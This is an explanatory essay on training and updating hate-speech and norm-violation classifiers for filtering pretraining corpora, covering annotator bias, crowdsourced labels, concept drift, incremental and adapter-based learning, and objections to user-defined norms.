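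### Whether classifiers inherit their annotators' norms

In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues tested how much it matters who labels the training data. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by ten crowdworkers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix. They then measured how many of the comments men called toxic the classifiers caught, and did the same for the comments women called toxic.

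| Training labels | Recall on men's labels | Recall on women's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men's | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Classifiers trained on women's labels were only one point better at matching women's labels than those trained on men's, and they had the same small advantage on men's labels. If the classifiers had mainly inherited one gender's norms, those trained on women's labels should have had a clear advantage on women's labels. Both kinds of classifier matched women's judgments less well than men's, perhaps because the women agreed with one another slightly less than the men did. Binns and colleagues describe this as more false alarms on women's labels, but their figures show more missed comments and similar rates of false alarms.

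The experiment is therefore weak evidence that classifiers inherit norms that differ by annotators' gender. The evidence on dialect is stronger, since classifiers did pick up a bias against African American English from their annotators' labels. The classifiers trained on a balanced mix had the highest recall on every set of test labels.

Binns and colleagues also argue that no classifier can be neutral, because people legitimately disagree about the limits of acceptable speech. Even if everyone agreed now, a classifier would keep applying today's judgments to future speech.

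### Labels that the public can inspect

Companies usually collect their labels privately, so outsiders cannot find out whose norms a classifier has learned. Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) propose a more public process in *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, a report for an international body called the Global Partnership on AI. They recommend that all social media platforms in a region share one training set, labeled by a representative sample of the region's residents.

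The annotators would choose whether a platform should remove each post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or promote it, so they would have to weigh free speech against harm. The classifier would learn the spread of their answers, and platforms could be more lenient where the annotators disagree.

That leniency could hurt minorities. In the example of the ten annotators, the immigrants' objections create the disagreement that would then protect the post.

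In a pilot study, 17 people labelled 333 tweets about India's 2019 election. A majority found 15 tweets unclassifiable. The annotators were unanimous on only 39 of the other 318. For 109 tweets, at least one person wanted the tweet removed and another wanted it promoted. One unusual answer is enough to put a tweet in that last group, so the figure exaggerates how divided the annotators were.

The pilot's annotators were also far from representative. Fourteen were Hindu and two were Muslim, and all had a degree or were studying for one. If a tweet attacked Muslims, a majority vote could easily override both Muslim annotators.

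The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.85 when it only had to separate tweets that should be removed or shown less from all other tweets. But the researchers did not compare it on the same tweets with a classifier trained without the pilot's labels, so it is unclear how much those labels helped.

In another experiment, 25 people looked at 290 pairs of tweets and said which one in each pair was more hateful. The researchers turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tweet i a strength θᵢ:

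P(i is judged more hateful than j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

If one tweet has a strength of 3 and another has a strength of 1, people should choose the first 75% of the time. Pairwise choices like this can rank texts without anyone deciding where acceptable speech ends, so a community can set that limit separately and change it later.

Chakraborti and colleagues accept that the law overrides the public's labels when it requires a text to be removed. Their proposal is for social media, but most of it could apply to a training corpus. Where a platform would show a text to fewer people, a developer could include it in the training data less often.

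### How words and norms change

"Gammon" is a British word for ham that has also become a political insult. A filter trained before the change would treat "He's such a gammon" as a remark about food. This is an example of concept drift, a change over time in what belongs in a category.

Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2022), in *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection*, are mainly interested in cases where the same behaviour gets a different verdict. If X is a text and y is its label, this means that

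Pₜ(y | X) ≠ Pᵤ(y | X)

for two dates t and u. There can be two reasons for such a change. The word may have a new meaning, as with "gammon", while the community's rule against insults stays the same. Or the meaning may stay the same while the rule changes, as when a group decides that its members may use a reclaimed slur. A language model can learn new meanings from recent text, but someone has to tell it about a new rule.

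A developer could tell a change in norms from a change in language by asking a community to judge the same set of texts every year, with a note explaining what the words meant when the author wrote them. If the community's judgments change, its norms have probably changed. If the judgments stay the same but the classifier makes more mistakes on new posts, the language has probably changed.

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models were worse at identifying the later hateful posts. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022.

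Much of this fall may come from a drop in the share of hateful posts in the data rather than from changing language. One small model caught no hateful posts in any year, apparently because it labelled everything harmless. Its scores on the harmless posts imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. That drop would have lowered GPT-4o's precision and cut its score to about 0.64 even if its recall and false-alarm rate had stayed the same.

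A second experiment isolates the effect of new words. The researchers took 341 sentences from Reddit and replaced one word in each with a recently coined word that means the same thing, such as "doomscrolling". The models' answers should not have changed, but GPT-4o changed its answer for 9.4% of the sentences and Perspective API for 2.9%. Six of the 20 models changed more than 10% of their answers. Newer models have learned from more recent text, but they will have the same problem with words that people coin after their training.

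Older tests may not reveal this weakness. The models' rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks were not clearly related to their rankings in either experiment. *HALTT* (2026) also cites studies in which classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

A training corpus contains text from many years, so the filter needs each page's date to work out what the author meant. A 1995 recipe for gammon should not count as abuse just because the word later became an insult. *HALTT* describes a lexicon of hateful word senses covering more than a century, which could help with this. It makes sense to use the current norm for the separate decision of whether the text is acceptable for training, because people today will use the model.

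### Updating a classifier in blocks

Retraining a classifier from scratch whenever a norm changes takes time and requires keeping all the old data. Incremental learning instead updates the existing classifier with new examples. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues tested this on edits to Wikipedia articles, where the norm was a ban on vandalism.

Their data consisted of 32,439 edits, of which 2,394 (about 7%) were vandalism. The software represents each edit as a set of measured features and processes the edits in blocks of 512:

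1. Count the vandalism and the ordinary edits in the block. A typical block might have 38 and 474.
2. Divide the larger number by the smaller one to decide how many small neural networks to train, in this case 12.
3. Give every network all 38 vandalism edits and a different set of 38 ordinary ones, so that each learns from balanced data.
4. Find the edits whose labels community members have changed, and copy them so that they have more influence.
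5. Train the networks, discard the block and wait for the next one.

The networks vote on each new edit. The researchers compared this method with one that updates the networks after every single edit.

The researchers trained the networks on half of the data, then altered the other half to simulate a change in norms. They sorted the 1,197 vandalism edits in the second half into four groups of similar edits and relabelled the largest group, 618 edits, as acceptable.

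| | Updated in blocks | Updated after every edit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vandalism caught, no change of norm | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Vandalism caught, with the change | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Newly permitted edits accepted | 87.1% | 92.8% |

The networks learned the new norm whether they were updated after every edit or in blocks. Updating after every edit made them more likely to accept the newly permitted edits, but also vandalism. Updating in blocks was more stable and took less than half as long.

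Recall makes these results look better than they are. When the norm did not change, the block method wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary edits. Ordinary edits far outnumbered vandalism, so only about 41% of the flagged edits were vandalism.

The change of norm was also artificial. No Wikipedia editors took part, and the simulated feedback was perfectly consistent, whereas real editors would contradict one another and might review only a few edits. The experiment only relaxed a norm, and a new prohibition could be harder to learn because early examples of the banned behaviour may be rare. It also tested vandalism rather than hate speech, so the figures don't show how well the method would adapt to a new coded insult.

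### Borrowing examples from other communities

A new or small community may not have enough examples to train a classifier. In *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation*, Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues (2023) train a classifier on examples from other communities and then adjust it to the new community.

The method uses adapters, which are small neural networks inserted between the layers of a language model. An adapter usually has about 3% as many parameters as the full model, and training changes only the adapter. Each kind of violation has its own adapter. If members identify a new kind, the software adds an adapter for it without changing the existing ones.

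For each kind of violation, the software builds a block of up to 256 texts, half with that violation and half with others. If there are too few examples, it makes more by swapping in synonyms or deleting words. Members then have to check the altered texts, because deleting a word may remove the insult.

The target community was again Wikipedia, with 639 hateful edits in six categories. The borrowed examples came from software engineers' Slack chats, conversations in which people abused chatbots, and hateful sentences that people and models wrote for research. The table gives F1 scores on the Wikipedia edits.

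| Category | Borrowed examples only | Wikipedia only | Borrowed, then Wikipedia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swearing | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Insults and ableism | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Racism | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Attacks on LGBTQIA+ people | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Misogyny | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Borrowed examples worked well when added to local ones but poorly when used in place of them. They helped most with misogyny, for which there were only 56 Wikipedia edits. The improvements in F1 for racism and sexual harassment could be due to chance.

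The test was easier than filtering a corpus, because all 639 edits were hateful and the classifier only had to identify the type of hate. Training on the Wikipedia edits made the classifier treat the word "gay" as a stronger sign of an attack on LGBTQIA+ people. This helps when every text is abusive, but on ordinary web pages it could lead the filter to remove harmless writing about gay people, as C4's word list did.

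One of the researchers labelled the categories on behalf of the whole community, so the results show that a classifier can learn one person's distinctions from a few hundred examples, but not how it would handle disagreement among members or a norm that changes over several years.

### From users' judgments to the next corpus

A developer could combine these methods into a filter for training text. They would first collect judgments from users and train a small, fast classifier on them. The classifier would then score every document in the corpus. The developer would store the scores without deleting the high-scoring documents, and decide at the start of each training run which documents to leave out.

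Storing six two-byte scores for each of the 38.7 billion documents that passed Olmo 3's basic filters would take about 460 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the documents themselves takes far more space, but a developer needs them to reconsider what it filtered out.

It would be best to keep separate scores for different groups. For the post in the ten-person example, the file could record that all immigrants but no other annotators are likely to object. If a is the predicted share of immigrants who object, b is the share of other people, and w is the weight given to immigrants, the combined score is

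s = w·a + (1 − w)·b

With a weight of 0.3, the post scores 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the filter keeps it. With a weight of 7/12, it scores 0.58 and the filter removes it. The developer could change the weight or the threshold years later without asking anyone to label the post again.

This works only if the stored predictions are still accurate. If a word gains a new meaning or people change their minds about a kind of joke, users have to judge new examples, and the developer has to retrain the classifier and score the corpus again. Even a classifier as fast as Pleias's Celadon would take about five weeks on one processor to score a billion passages. Developers could reduce the work by first rescoring only documents that resemble the examples users now judge differently.

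Parts of this process already exist. Reflection, Pleias and the developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash use software to score their texts or count the words in them. There is no public evidence that any of them trains that software on users' judgments or has filtered a corpus again because users' norms changed.

The closest documented practice is about consent. The developers of Apertus apply website owners' current opt-outs to text from earlier crawls, as a filter for changing norms would apply current norms to old text. But an opt-out is a clear instruction in a standard format, so nobody has to predict what the owner would say.

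Updating the corpus, for example by deleting a page, does not change a model that has already been trained on it, because the model doesn't look anything up in the corpus when it answers. Pretraining turns the text into small adjustments to billions of parameters and mixes the effects of different pages together. A new norm can affect pretraining only when the developer trains another model.

Until then, developers can train the existing model further or give a guardrail model a new written policy. A policy can be changed in minutes, so it is better suited to a coded insult that appeared last week. Corpus filters are better for norms that are likely to last as long as the model is in use. If a developer has published a model's parameters, other people may keep using the old version indefinitely.

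Private information is an exception to the practice of storing filtered text instead of deleting it. Keeping a file of people's medical details in case norms change would create a new risk of leaks, and people who ask for their information to be deleted have usually not agreed to have it stored for later review.

### Objections to user-defined norms

Organised groups could take over the process. If anyone can vote, a political movement could send its supporters to label criticism of it as hateful. The block method would be particularly vulnerable because it copies relabelled edits until they match the number of vandalism edits in the block, so two determined people could have a large effect. If members relabelled only two edits in a block with 38 cases of vandalism, the software would copy each one 19 times.

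Chakraborti and colleagues propose inviting a random sample of people, which makes this much harder than an open vote does. Developers could also test every update on an older set of judgments and investigate sudden changes before accepting them. These safeguards slow the filter's response to real changes, but the delay matters little if a developer uses the corpus only once every few months.

Gordon and colleagues also warn that a developer could deliberately leave a group off the jury, or blame the jury for decisions the developer made. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people challenge it, and they hold the developer responsible for whatever its classifier does.

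Another objection is that asking targeted people to judge texts burdens them with reading abuse. A jury system partly avoids this, because it can use a person's earlier ratings to predict many new ones. But it first needs ratings from enough people in each group, and they would have to rate more texts as norms change. Developers can pay them properly, let them skip texts and use active learning to reduce how much they read. The pilot in India let annotators skip tweets.

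Annotators may also have to reveal their religion or sexual orientation so that the developer can assign them to a group. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might recover these details from the data or the model. Developers should at least store them separately and tell annotators about the risk.

Local norms can also be unjust. Members of a racist forum might agree unanimously that racial abuse is acceptable, and members of a conservative one might want to remove every mention of gay people. Measuring these norms accurately would only make the filter better at enforcing them. The usual reply is to set limits that no community can override, beginning with the law. But laws can be unjust too, and they don't cover a great deal of harmful speech. Any further limits would have to come from the developer or some wider public, so user-defined norms can reduce a developer's power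 over the filter but not remove it.

The hardest objection to corpus filtering is that one model serves communities with opposed norms. A support group may want frank discussion of suicide, while a children's forum wants none. Deleting such discussion from the training text suits the children's forum but not the support group, and it changes the model for everyone who uses it.

Developers could delete only what nearly every group rejects and apply local norms after training, through a guardrail policy or a separate adapter for each community. That would suit both forums. It would work less well for the ten-person example, because requiring broad agreement before deletion would overrule the three immigrants again.

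Keeping the post with a label that records who objected is a better compromise. The model could then learn that many immigrants consider the remark hateful, and a forum for immigrants could block it even if other communities allow it. This does not satisfy someone who thinks no model should learn from such posts. If everyone shares one corpus, either that person or those who want to keep the text will have to accept a decision they oppose.
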